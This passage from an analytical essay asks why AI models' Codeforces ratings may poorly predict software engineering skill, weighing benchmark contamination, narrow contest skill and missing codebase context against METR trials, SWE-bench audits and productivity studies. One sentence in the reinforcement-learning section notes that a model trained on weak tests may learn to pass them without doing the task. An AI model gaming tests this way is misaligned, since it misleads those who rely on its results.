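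The method is weakest when the same puzzle is told with a different story. "Backspace", the typing problem with two strings, could be rewritten as a problem about parcels that a worker removes from a conveyor belt in pairs, with the same solution but little text in common. The search might also miss a page containing only the code. Because developers rarely publish their training data, outsiders have to trust both the search and the developer's judgement of what counts as a match.

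Neither defence works if the model can search the web during the test. A problem from last month may be newer than all of the training data and still have an editorial online. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues criticise LiveCodeBench, an earlier benchmark, for this weakness. They saved their own problems while the contests were running, before accepted solutions or explanations had appeared online, and tested the models without web access.

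But saving a problem early does not keep it out of later models' training data. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues also tested o4-mini, which OpenAI released after they had assembled the problems, so for that model they relied on its stated cutoff of May 2024. Benchmarks of this kind need a constant supply of new problems. The mathematics comparison recommends using competitions from the last three to six months.

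Running the model during the contest avoids most of these difficulties, provided that it has no internet access or that no solutions are online yet. The problems are new, and nobody has published an answer. The organisers may still have reused an old idea without noticing, but this would also help any human contestant who knew it.

### Falling ratings in later rounds

Ratings can fall over time even if no model has seen the problems. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues found a sharp fall for o3-mini, in addition to the falls described earlier for o4-mini-high (from above 2300 to around 1900) and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Human contestants' ratings seldom drop that far in a few rounds.

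If contamination were responsible, each model's performance should have fallen at its own training cutoff, which was September 2023 for o3-mini, May 2024 for o4-mini-high and January 2025 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But all three fell in the most recent rounds of a collection that ends in April 2025, more than a year after o3-mini's cutoff. The cause is therefore probably in the contests, although Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the latest cutoff and the largest fall, may also have seen some of the earlier problems.

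Zheng, Cheng and colleagues suggest that problem setters had begun to target the models' weaknesses to deter cheating. Setters could have done this by giving draft problems to a public model and rewriting those it solved. When Google announced AlphaCode 2, one Codeforces user proposed adding AIs to the testers of new rounds, at least for the middle problems of Div. 2. But Zheng, Cheng and colleagues offer no evidence from setters, and according to *FAIR* (2025), few researchers had studied how language models affect the people who write contest problems.

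Cheating could also have lowered the estimates more directly. If some contestants used AI to solve a problem, Codeforces would rate the problem as easier than it was. A model would then lose more points for failing it and gain fewer for solving it. Part of the fall may also be chance, since a peak is the best result in a noisy series and estimates from single contests often differ by hundreds of points.

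If setters did write problems to exploit current models' weaknesses, forecasters would be predicting a rating threshold whose difficulty changed over time. The same model could meet the threshold one year and miss it the next because the problems had changed. A later model could pass it partly because setters had not yet learned that model's weaknesses.

### How much contamination can explain

Contamination probably inflated some scores between 2022 and 2024. GPT-4's results are the clearest case, and the gaps in *ELABORATION* are consistent with a smaller effect in later models. In 2023, forecasters had good reason to discount high scores on old Codeforces problems.

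Training on past problems did not affect every kind of contest equally. *ALE-Bench* (2025) tests models on AtCoder's heuristic problems, and no model's performance changed noticeably around its training cutoff. These problems have no single final answer to memorize, so remembering someone else's program may help less.

Contamination does not explain elite performance. AI systems achieved the live results of 2025 and 2026, from Olympiad gold to the AtCoder finals, without internet access and on problems written for those events. The problems that OpenAI's system solved at AtCoder included two that no human finalist solved, so it had no published solutions to those two to memorise. The systems had certainly trained on thousands of older problems and may have recognised familiar techniques, as Leblond suggested AlphaCode 2 did. But human champions prepare in the same way, and applying known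 techniques to new problems is a large part of what a Codeforces rating measures.

This leaves the argument's fourth step unsupported for the best systems. Their contest skill is real, so anyone who thinks a high rating is weak evidence of ability in software work needs another reason. Contamination is also not a reason to prefer repository benchmarks, since it may inflate scores on SWE-bench Verified too.

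## Second explanation: contest skill is narrow

The best AI systems can solve new contest problems, but a high rating may be weak evidence of other abilities. Contests test a small set of abilities under conditions that are rare in ordinary engineering, and developers can train a model for exactly those conditions. The model's rating could then rise by two thousand points while its work on existing software improved much less.

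### What a contest task supplies

"Backspace", the typing problem described earlier, defines every permitted input and the correct output for each. An engineer asked to make an import faster has to find out which import, how fast is fast enough and what must not change. Much of an engineer's work is deciding what the program should do, which a contest problem already specifies.

A contestant also knows that a solution exists, because the setter has already written one that runs within the limits. Those limits give clues to the method. One problem in *LiveCodeBench Pro*, "Group Projects", asks for the number of ways to split up to 200 numbers into groups so that the gaps between the largest and smallest number in each group add up to at most 1,000. An obvious approach fills in a table of partial results, which takes up to 200 × 200 × 100,000 = 4 billion steps, far too many for the two-second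 limit. A table that went only up to the cap of 1,000 would take 40 million steps, which is fast enough, so a contestant can guess the size of the intended table before knowing how to fill it. Engineers rarely get such hints, and they are sometimes asked for something that can't be built.

The contest judge quickly returns a verdict that covers everything that counts. In a company, automatic tests check part of a change, reviewers check more, and users may find the remaining bugs months later. Contest programs are also short, and nobody has to maintain them after the round, so clear names and a sensible structure earn no points.

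Contest skill should help with engineering work that resembles a contest, such as speeding up a function that already has thorough tests.

### Why reinforcement learning improves such tasks first

OpenAI built o1 and o3 with reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model attempts a task many times, each attempt is scored, and the model becomes more likely to write the kind of text that scored well.

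A model learns from pass-or-fail marks only if they vary between attempts at the same problem. If the model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the variance of its mark is p(1 − p), which is zero when p is 0 or 1 and highest when p is one half. Contest archives suit this kind of training because they contain thousands of problems with difficulty ratings from 800 to 3500. Some are always at a level where the model succeeds occasionally, and it starts to solve harder ones as it improves.

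Marking is also fast. If a judge needs two seconds per program, one computer can mark a million attempts in 23 days, and a hundred can do it in under six hours. If an engineer spent half an hour reviewing each attempt, a million reviews would take 500,000 hours, or about 250 years of full-time work. Short tasks also make each mark more informative, because it applies to one program and the reasoning just before it. A single mark at the end of a month-long project would give little indication of which of thousands of decisions had been good.

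Strict tests matter because a model trained on weak ones may learn to pass the tests without doing the task. o3 learned to check its fast programs by comparing their outputs with those of slow, simple ones. This check works only when the task determines the right answer for every input, as a contest problem does.

This explains why contest scores should rise early, but it doesn't permanently limit other skills. Developers can train models on other work once they can mark it automatically, and Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that developers are investing heavily in training tasks for particular industries.

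### What the medallists found in mid-2025

*LiveCodeBench Pro* had 584 problems when Zheng, Cheng and colleagues published it in June 2025, drawn from Codeforces, university championships and informatics olympiads. Olympiad medallists labelled each problem by topic and by the kind of thinking it mainly required:

- **Knowledge-heavy** problems become much easier for someone who knows a standard technique. One asks for the fewest changes that make one string of zeros and ones appear inside another, where each string can have a million digits. Comparing them at every position could take 250 billion steps, but a well-known algorithm, the fast Fourier transform, counts all the mismatches in one pass.
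- **Logic-heavy** problems need a long, careful derivation, as "Group Projects" does.
- **Observation-heavy** problems depend on a single insight. In "Colouring Game", two players take turns repainting pairs of red and blue cells, and the player who can't move loses. Whoever starts with more cells of their colour wins. If the numbers are equal, only the lengths of the alternating stretches matter, and the results for long stretches repeat every 34 cells. Once the solver has noticed this, the program takes about twenty lines.

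Models did well on knowledge-heavy and logic-heavy problems. o4-mini-high, the best of the twenty models tested, performed above grandmaster level in combinatorics, dynamic programming (building an answer from a table of smaller cases) and segment trees (a structure for answering questions about parts of a list). Most models' ratings fell below 1500 in game theory and other observation-heavy topics. People's results varied less between topics than the models' results did.

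The medallists also reviewed 125 failed submissions from o3-mini and 125 from human contestants with similar ratings, line by line. o3-mini made 34 more errors in the algorithm itself than the humans did, and 25 fewer in turning a sound algorithm into code. Only the humans forgot to initialise variables or misread the input format. o3-mini's programs failed the example printed in the problem statement 45 more times than the humans' programs did, but o3-mini, unlike the humans, could not run its code before submitting it. That part of the difference comes from the test conditions and should shrink for a model that can run its code.

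Extended reasoning helped more on some topics than others. DeepSeek-R1 was almost 1,400 points ahead of DeepSeek V3, its non-reasoning counterpart, in combinatorics and about 700 ahead on segment trees. DeepSeek's gain was almost its smallest in game theory, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet did slightly worse with reasoning on. But game theory was among the five topics that gained most when o4-mini had ten tries, along with greedy problems (where a simple rule picks each step) and problems with many special cases. This is probably because a solver can often guess the pattern in such problems without proving it.

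### o3, problem by problem

The appendix to *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* reports how many of o3's 1,162 attempts at each problem were correct. These counts often don't match human difficulty ratings. On problem 1965D, rated 2900, 690 attempts (59%) were correct. On 1943B, rated 2000, only one was correct, and it was not among the ten that OpenAI submitted. By the rating formula, a contestant rated 2724 would solve the first problem about 27% of the time and the second 98% of the time.

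The same formula can turn each success rate into a rating. A contestant who solves a 2900-rated problem 59% of the time has a rating of about

2900 + 400 × log₁₀(690/472) ≈ 2966,

whereas one correct program in 1,162 on a 2000-rated problem corresponds to about 774. o3 thus looks like an international grandmaster or a near-beginner, depending on the problem. Such contrasts occurred even within a single contest. In the round that contained 1943B, 73% of the programs for a problem rated 2400 were correct, compared with 10% for one rated 1300.

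People would show some of this unevenness too. A difficulty rating averages over many contestants, and a person who could attempt each problem a thousand times with a fresh mind might solve one nearly always and another almost never. A few ratings are also doubtful. o3 failed every attempt at two problems rated 1900 and 2000, but both came last in their contests, right after problems rated 3500, so they were probably much harder than rated. A rating of 2000 is plausible for 1943B, which was the second problem of its round.

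OpenAI's table doesn't list problem types, so we can't confirm from it that o3 failed mainly on problems that needed an insight. The table does imply that a model's rating is an average over problems that people find similar but the model may not. Software work is much further removed from the problems behind that average.

### What the contest wins of 2026 changed

In mid-2025, none of the twenty models tested solved any problem in the hard tier of *LiveCodeBench Pro*, which covers ratings above 3000. GPT-5.2 later reportedly solved a third of the hard problems it was given, and OpenAI's AtCoder win in July 2026 is stronger evidence that models can solve hard problems. The finalists would have known the standard techniques, so the two problems that only OpenAI's system solved probably required an insight or derivation that the finalists missed.

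Weakness at original insight is therefore no longer a good reason to dismiss elite contest results. However, the winning system may still have weaknesses on some types of problem that the contest's five problems didn't expose.

Limited evidence from ordinary models also suggests that the differences between topics are shrinking. Jha and Jha divided their 315 old Codeforces problems equally among seven topics. When they told the models to plan before coding, GPT-4o did worst on greedy problems, solving 29%, compared with 37% overall. Claude Sonnet 4.6, released in February 2026, solved between 60% and 69% in every topic. With 45 problems per topic, differences of that size could easily be due to chance. Most failures, 92% for GPT-4o and 70% for Claude, were still programs that ran without trouble but gave wrong answers. This agrees with the medallists' finding that the algorithm is usually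 at fault. The pass rates are unreliable, though, because the tests were lenient and the models may have memorised solutions.

The rest of the narrowness argument is about work outside contests. If contest skill doesn't carry over to that work, the models that do best in contests shouldn't reliably do best on repository tasks.

### Contest ratings beside repository scores

The table below pairs ratings from *LiveCodeBench Pro*, which allowed one attempt and no tools, with scores on SWE-bench Verified.

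| Model | Rating in *LiveCodeBench Pro* | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 592 | 33.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 617 | 49% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 992 | 62.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1992 | 63.8% |
| o4-mini-high | 2116 | 68.1% |

The figures for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are the developers' own, as quoted in *Chinese Language Is Not More Efficient Than English in Vibe Coding* (2026). The score for Claude 3.7 Sonnet comes from Daily AI Bites' *OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini*, the one for Gemini 2.5 Pro from the technology site Beebom, and the one for o4-mini from Weights & Biases' *OpenAI roles out o3, o4-Mini and Codex CLI*.

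The models rank in the same order in both columns, but the gaps between them differ. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have almost equal contest ratings but differ by 16 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified. o4-mini-high's rating is 1,124 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, which implies odds of about 650 to one in its favor in a contest, yet it scored only six percentage points higher on SWE-bench Verified.

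Even the order depends on the setup. The Pulse, a newsletter, reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat OpenAI's new models by about 1.5 points, but only with a custom scaffold, the program around a model that lets it search files, edit them and run tests. A rank correlation shows how much this matters. It compares each model's place in the two orders:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a model's two places and n is the number of models. The result is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones.

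For the four leading models of spring 2025 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini-high), the sign of the rank correlation between Codeforces rating and SWE-bench Verified score depends on one developer's choice of scaffold for Claude. If we assume that o3-mini (rated 1777), the oldest of the four, did worst on SWE-bench Verified, then Claude and o3-mini swap places between the two rankings, so Σd² = 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. With the custom scaffold, Claude moves from third place on SWE-bench Verified to first, Σd² rises to 12, and ρ falls to −0.2. Putting o3-mini in any other place on SWE-bench Verified gives a correlation between 0.4 and 1 without the scaffold, and between −0.8 and −0.4 with it. Four models are also too few to draw a conclusion from, since random orders would give 0.8 or more one time in six.

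Across the five models in the table, the correlation is 1, or 0.7 with the custom scaffold. The correlation looks stronger here, but the models came out over roughly a year in which nearly every score improved.

OpenAI's other testing choices matter less. It ran SWE-bench on 477 of the 500 tasks, at high reasoning effort. If o4-mini had failed all 23 missing tasks, it would have scored about 65%, still slightly ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

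Models rank differently in independent tests than in the developers' figures. On Princeton's *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, a small subset of the tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 26% and o4-mini 6%, the reverse of their order in contests. But o4-mini ran at low effort, and DeepSeek V3 appears twice in the same list, at 24% and 10%, so the scaffold probably accounts for some of the difference. Vals AI's *New Finance Agent Benchmark Released* includes SWE-bench results from a single shared scaffold, on which Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 35.6% and GPT-4o 27.2%. That matches their contest order (1334 and 592), although GPT-4o scored six points less than OpenAI had reported. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that its scores also rose significantly in February 2026, when Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, environments and token limits.

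These comparisons suggest a loose positive relationship between contest and repository skill. They don't support using a contest rating to choose between two leading models for repository work.

### Whether benchmark scores separate statistically

The separation is weak across a larger set of benchmarks. Epoch AI calculated rank correlations between at least 15 benchmarks of mathematics, coding, reasoning and other skills, and the median was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories, so a model that ranks high on a mathematics test usually ranks high on a coding test too. Epoch AI warns that comparing models from different years inflates such correlations, because a model from 2025 beats one from 2019 on almost any test.

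Greg Burnham of Epoch AI used principal component analysis to look for separate abilities in models' benchmark scores. The method finds the weighted sums of scores that account for as much of the variance between models as possible. The first component accounted for about half the variance. Every benchmark had a positive weight in it, including SWE-bench Verified at 0.23 and the hardest FrontierMath problems at 0.19, so Burnham calls it "general capability".

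The second component was only borderline significant compared with random data. Models scored high on it if they were good at operating computers, doing simulated office work and playing a factory-building game, and low if they were good at understanding images and at the hardest mathematics. Five versions of Claude, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had the highest scores, so Burnham named the component "Claudiness". o4-mini was among the five lowest-scoring models.

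This fits the pattern in the table, where Claude did far better on repositories than its contest rating would suggest. But it isn't a direct test, because SWE-bench Verified was not among the benchmarks with the largest weights in the second component, and neither component gave a large weight to a contest rating. The analysis mainly separates operating a computer over many steps from vision and mathematics. Burnham also had to use similar models to estimate missing scores, and the *ADELE technical blog* objects that he used mostly reasoning and mathematics benchmarks. The blog lists earlier studies that found either one or three underlying abilities, depending on the models and tests.

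Burnham sees two possible explanations for the strong first component. A single ability may drive most scores, or developers may work on many separate abilities at once because customers want them all. He takes Claudiness as a little evidence for separate abilities, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models didn't become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a result. If abilities are separate, a high contest rating mostly reflects what a developer chose to train, and it would predict good repository work only if the developer trained for that too.

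### Gains along OpenAI's models

Within OpenAI's own series, the two kinds of score rose together. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* reports the gain on SWE-bench Verified from each model to the next:

| Model | Estimated Codeforces rating | Gain in rating | Gain on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 808 | – | – |
| o1-preview | 1258 | 450 | 8.1 points |
| o1 | 1673 | 415 | 8.6 points |
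| o3 | 2724 | 1,051 | 22.8 points |

From GPT-4o to o3, each additional percentage point on SWE-bench Verified came with 46 to 56 Codeforces rating points at every step. The three SWE-bench gains add up to 39.5 points, which would raise GPT-4o's 33.2% to 72.7% for o3. OpenAI announced a score one point lower, so one of the gains is probably slightly off. OpenAI concluded that better reasoning helps outside contests, and a strict version of the narrow-skill explanation can't account for these figures.

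OpenAI also tested the earlier models on HackerRank Astra, a set of 65 multi-file projects built with common web frameworks. It has no public tests, so a model can't improve its answers by checking them against examples. On the first try, o1-preview scored about 10 percentage points higher than GPT-4o, and o1 scored another 3 points higher, at 63.9%. o1's Codeforces rating was 415 points higher than o1-preview's, so its small gain on Astra suggests that contest skill transferred less to these projects than to SWE-bench Verified.

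Neither result proves that practice on contests improves repository work. Each model in the series had more reinforcement learning than the one before. If that training covered many kinds of task, both scores would rise without either skill helping the other. The setups also differed. OpenAI had not trained o1-preview to edit files or run code, so it tested the model with Agentless, an open-source scaffold. Better tool use in later models may explain part of the gain.

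Comparing o1 with o1-ioi would be a cleaner test because they differ mainly in o1-ioi's further training on programming problems, but OpenAI's paper gives no SWE-bench score for o1-ioi. Without it, the steady gains mean that a higher rating was a good sign of better repository work within one company's series. The comparison between Claude and o4-mini suggests that this does not hold across companies.

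Small differences in rating are not very informative, even between OpenAI's own models. o4-mini's reported rating of 2719 was slightly higher than o3's 2706, but on SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs with real prices, o4-mini earned $56,375 and o3 earned $65,250.

### The programmers Google hired

Peter Norvig, a research director at Google, said in a talk that winning programming contests was a negative factor for job performance there. He suggested that contest winners were used to producing a solution fast and moving on, while more reflective people did better at the job. Bloggers cited the remark years later as proof that contest skill doesn't carry over to engineering.

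Contest skill and job performance can be negatively correlated among employees even if contest skill helps on the job. *Berkson's paradox* (2015) illustrates this with a university that scores applicants from 0 to 100 on contests and on jobs, and admits those whose scores total at least 150. An admitted applicant with 55 on contests must have at least 95 on jobs, while one with 100 on contests may have only 50. If the two scores are unrelated and evenly spread among applicants, their correlation among those admitted is −0.5.

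*Norvig's claim that programming competitions correlate negatively with being good* (2015) describes a simulation in which contest skill and job skill had a slight positive correlation in the population. Among employees, the correlation stayed positive, at almost 0.2, when the company hired the right people, but turned negative when the company gave contests too much weight in hiring.

Google may have given weight to contest results when hiring. In *No, programming competitions don't produce bad engineers*, Furrow (2017) writes that the company hired him as an intern after one phone interview, when he had a physics degree, no experience and a good result in Code Jam, Google's own contest. He later became Code Jam's engineering lead. By his account, which he admits is partly hearsay, the study recorded only whether people had taken part in contests, so a champion and someone who had lost a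 regional round counted the same. He also says the model scored many related facts about each person, so the score for any one of them meant little on its own.

Norvig later wrote that the correlation had held in a small initial data set and disappeared when Google gathered more data. The human evidence therefore gives no reason to think that contest skill harms engineering. It also can't show how much contest skill helps, because everyone in the data had already passed Google's interviews.

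A similar filter may affect comparisons between AI models. Developers mostly release models that are good at something, so the leading models of any season exclude those that are poor at both contests and repository work. The correlation between the two skills could therefore be lower among the four models of spring 2025 than among all the models developers trained.

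## Third explanation: contests contain no codebase

The third explanation is that contest tasks lack the surrounding code and knowledge that real work depends on. A developer who repairs an existing project changes code that other people wrote, often over many years, and other developers decide whether to accept the change.

### One repair, from report to release

A task from SWE-bench Verified, reprinted in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), shows what a codebase adds. The task is to repair Django, a Python framework for building websites, in response to a complaint that it queries its database during a login even when it has no username to look up.

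The method responsible, `authenticate`, works in three steps:

1. If it has received no username, it looks for one under whatever name the site uses for its login field, such as "email".
2. It searches the database for that user.
3. If the user exists, it checks the password. Otherwise it scrambles the password anyway and discards the result.

The official repair adds two lines between steps 1 and 2. They end the method if the username or the password is still missing.

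The developer first has to find the code that needs changing. Here the bug report names the method, so a text search leads to `django/contrib/auth/backends.py`. Many reports describe only a symptom, and the search can then take longer than the repair. Contestants skip this step because they write the whole program themselves.

The developer also has to follow conventions that the report doesn't mention, while contests have no such unwritten rules. The new lines must return an empty result instead of raising an error, because Django can try several login methods and moves on to the next one after an empty result. The scrambling in step 3 makes a login attempt for a missing account take about as long as one for a real account, so an attacker can't tell from the timing which accounts exist. A newcomer tidying up the method might delete it as wasted work.

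The position of the two lines matters because other code depends on the method. When OpenAI prompted GPT-5.2 to recall this repair, the model wrote the correct two lines but put them before step 1. The username isn't set yet at that point if a site supplies the login name as "email", so every such login would fail. Sites that supply a "username" would be unaffected. A contest program can't break other code this way because no other program depends on it.

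A contest would test only the decision about exactly when the method should stop. That decision is easy and has a right answer for every input.

Working code must still be reviewed and released before users benefit from it. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) describes the usual sequence. The developer submits a pull request, which asks the project to adopt the change. Other developers read it, may require modifications, and merge it into the main version. Later, someone packages the merged changes into a numbered release, which users install. SWE-bench Verified covers the search, the condition and the danger of breaking something, but not review or release.

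### Experienced developers with and without AI

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial, run for METR, that covered the work up to and including review. Between February and June 2025, 16 developers completed 246 tasks on large open-source projects. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had contributed to them for an average of five years.

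Each developer listed real tasks from their project and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded their screens and reported their working time, including time spent on changes that reviewers requested. Because they defined the tasks before the coin flip, they could not make AI look better by splitting the work into smaller pieces or counting longer code as more output.

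| Estimate | Effect of allowing AI on completion time |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Forecast by the developers beforehand | −24% |
| The developers' own estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

METR later put the uncertainty range for the measured slowdown at 2% to 39%. The unadjusted averages differed by 34%, but the AI tasks happened to be slightly harder, so Becker and colleagues used the developers' forecasts to correct for this.

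One task was to fix a function that splits text into sentences. Given "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!", it returned the extra exclamation marks as separate sentences. The developer expected the fix to take an hour without AI and 45 minutes with it. The coin flip assigned the task to be done without AI, and the developer finished in 24 minutes.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. Three concern the codebase: the developers knew it very well, it was large and old, and much of the relevant knowledge was unwritten. One developer said the AI chose the wrong places to edit. Another found it hard to explain to the model that a particular line had to stay for backward compatibility. The slowdown was larger on tasks developers rated as familiar. On unfamiliar ones, several found AI useful, and one thought it had saved three hours on a first attempt at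 Git hooks, scripts that run automatically when a developer saves changes.

The other two causes were the AI's low reliability and developers' excessive optimism about it. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and often spent time reading and testing the code they rejected. They kept using AI partly because they believed it was saving them time.

This supports the missing-context explanation, but Becker and colleagues warn that their subsets are too small for firm conclusions about any single cause. The two Claude models in the trial also had estimated contest ratings below 1000, so the trial can't show whether a model with an elite rating would have helped more in the same codebases.

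### The follow-up trial

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. They completed more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories. METR (2026) reports that the original developers now took 18% less time when they could use AI, with an uncertainty range from 38% less to 9% more. For the new developers, the estimate was 4% less time, with a range from 15% less to 9% more.

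Both ranges include zero, and METR considers the data unreliable. Many developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI, so some declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of doing them without AI. One described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. Such choices remove the largest time savings from the data, so METR thinks the true speed-up was probably higher. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have discouraged people from taking part.

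If the missing-context explanation were right, the new developers should have gained more, because METR recruited them from a wider range of projects, including smaller and younger ones. Their estimated gain was smaller, but the ranges overlap so much that this is only weak evidence against the explanation.

### Whether maintainers would accept the patches

METR (2026) studied whether maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project, would accept patches that pass SWE-bench's tests. Four maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written patches from five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025. Nearly all the patches had passed the benchmark's hidden tests. The maintainers were not told whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

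The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that their projects had accepted years before, and approved only 68% of them. METR divided each model's approval rate by this figure to allow for differences of opinion between reviewers. If the maintainers would merge 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score is 50%.

After this adjustment, the models' scores were on average 24 percentage points lower than their SWE-bench scores. About half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. The reasons included poor code quality, damage to other parts of the project, and failure to solve the reported problem.

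In an earlier and much smaller check, METR had also seen patches that worked but didn't fit the project. Its *Research Update* (2025) assessed patches for missing tests, missing documentation and formatting errors as well as faulty logic. Tests of what a program does will miss most of these problems.

The reasons for failure changed as models improved. Claude Opus 4's patches were accepted hardly more often than those of its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many failed only on code quality, whereas earlier patches had failed the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality. GPT-5's code quality was clearly worse than the Anthropic models'. These differences suggest that developers can train models to follow conventions, as they can train them for contests.

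METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human contributor reads the reviewer's comments and tries again. The maintainers also worked without the automatic checks that their projects normally run. METR found weak evidence that acceptance rates were improving about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores. The difference shrank to 4 points, with a standard error of 12, when METR counted only models that were the best at their release.

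### The repository benchmarks lost their value too

Forecasters could have replaced contest ratings with repository benchmarks, which at least require a model to work in existing code. In 2023, the best model tested on the original SWE-bench solved 1.96% of the issues. By February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%. The two benchmarks use different sets of tasks, but that can't account for such a large rise. Models with access to a project's files could clearly use them, as the missing-context explanation predicts.

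Progress then slowed, with scores rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI investigated why. It selected the 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in the tests or description of 82 tasks (59.4%).

In one task, the user wants pylint, a tool that checks Python code, to show declared types in its diagrams. The hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the user's report never mentions, so a correct repair that uses any other name fails. In another, the original developers had fixed three problems at once. The task describes only one of them, but the tests check all three.

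Those 82 tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark. A solver that passed every sound task and none of the faulty ones would score 83.6%, so 80.9% was already close to the practical maximum. Survey respondents had forecast a median of 88% for the end of 2025, unaware that reaching it would require a model to pass at least 22 faulty tasks.

OpenAI identified 31 tasks that GPT-5.2 had solved although they were almost impossible from the description alone. One requires a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model's reasoning included the fact that a later version of Django had introduced it. These tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the best score had risen in the previous six months.

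OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three other models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the tasks. All three could reproduce parts of some official repairs or problem descriptions. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the corrected pattern for valid usernames in one task when given only the task's identifier. OpenAI concluded that every model it tested had seen some of the problems in training. It stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

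METR's maintainers had found far fewer cases of tests rejecting good work. They reviewed failed patches for 27 issues and judged a patch valid for only one of them. Both results can be true, because OpenAI looked only at tasks that a strong model often failed, and a patch that fails a faulty test may have other defects. METR's sample was small and came from three projects, so its figure probably understates the problem among the hardest tasks.

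SWE-bench Pro has longer and more realistic tasks, and the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported similar faults in this benchmark. An automated review with final human judgement found 200 faulty tasks, and a separate group of engineers found 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are faulty and has withdrawn its recommendation of the benchmark.

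If 30% of the tasks are faulty, about 512 are sound. A model that scores 80.3% passes 587, so at least 75 of its passes are on faulty tasks. Some faulty tasks have tests so weak that an incomplete repair passes, which would inflate the score. Others have tests that reject correct work, which would lower it. The net effect is unclear.

The July audit concerns faulty tasks. OpenAI had written in February that training exposure was rarer in SWE-bench Pro than in SWE-bench Verified, and that no model could reproduce a complete official repair. A benchmark can therefore lose its value for reasons other than contamination. Tests that developers wrote to check one repair can be a poor standard for judging others.

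A question about a SWE-bench score would therefore have had some of the same problems as one about a Codeforces rating. Models approached the top of the scale within about two and a half years, and part of the remaining difference between their scores came from the test itself.

### What developers produced in 2026

Measuring developers' output avoids the benchmarks' faulty tests but has its own problems. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

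Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, the average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Part of the increase was a general trend in the company, so He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Their preferred estimate of the gain from AI is 1.46 times. Output rose by about 12% when a developer adopted AI and then grew with accumulated use.

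He and his colleagues looked for signs that developers had merely adapted to the target. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers were not splitting their work into smaller pieces, and longer hours explained at most a fifth of the gain. But bug fixes increased faster than new features, and the data can't show whether some of those fixes repaired faults in AI-written code.

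The size of the effect remains uncertain. Two other statistical methods gave average gains from adoption of 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level. The company also had unusual advantages, including unlimited spending on AI tools, so He and colleagues treat their estimates as an upper bound for the industry.

The comparison between old and new code matters most for the missing-context explanation. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories the company had created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones. The 12% gain was not statistically significant, but the difference between the two gains was. This fits the explanation, because older code contains more history and unwritten knowledge. However, the newer repositories also use more modern programming languages and frameworks, which models may know better.

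In a May 2026 paper, Demirer and colleagues followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers, using Microsoft's records of AI use along with public activity. They matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had AI tools. The estimates below give the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

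| Output per developer | Multiple of what it would have been without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Repositories worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The gains shrink at every stage between writing code and releasing software. Autocomplete alone shows the same pattern, with 228% more lines of code, 36% more commits and 10% more releases. Counting releases may understate the effect, because a team on a fixed schedule can put more into each release without releasing more often. The number of projects rose by only 50%, so most of the extra code did not go into new projects.

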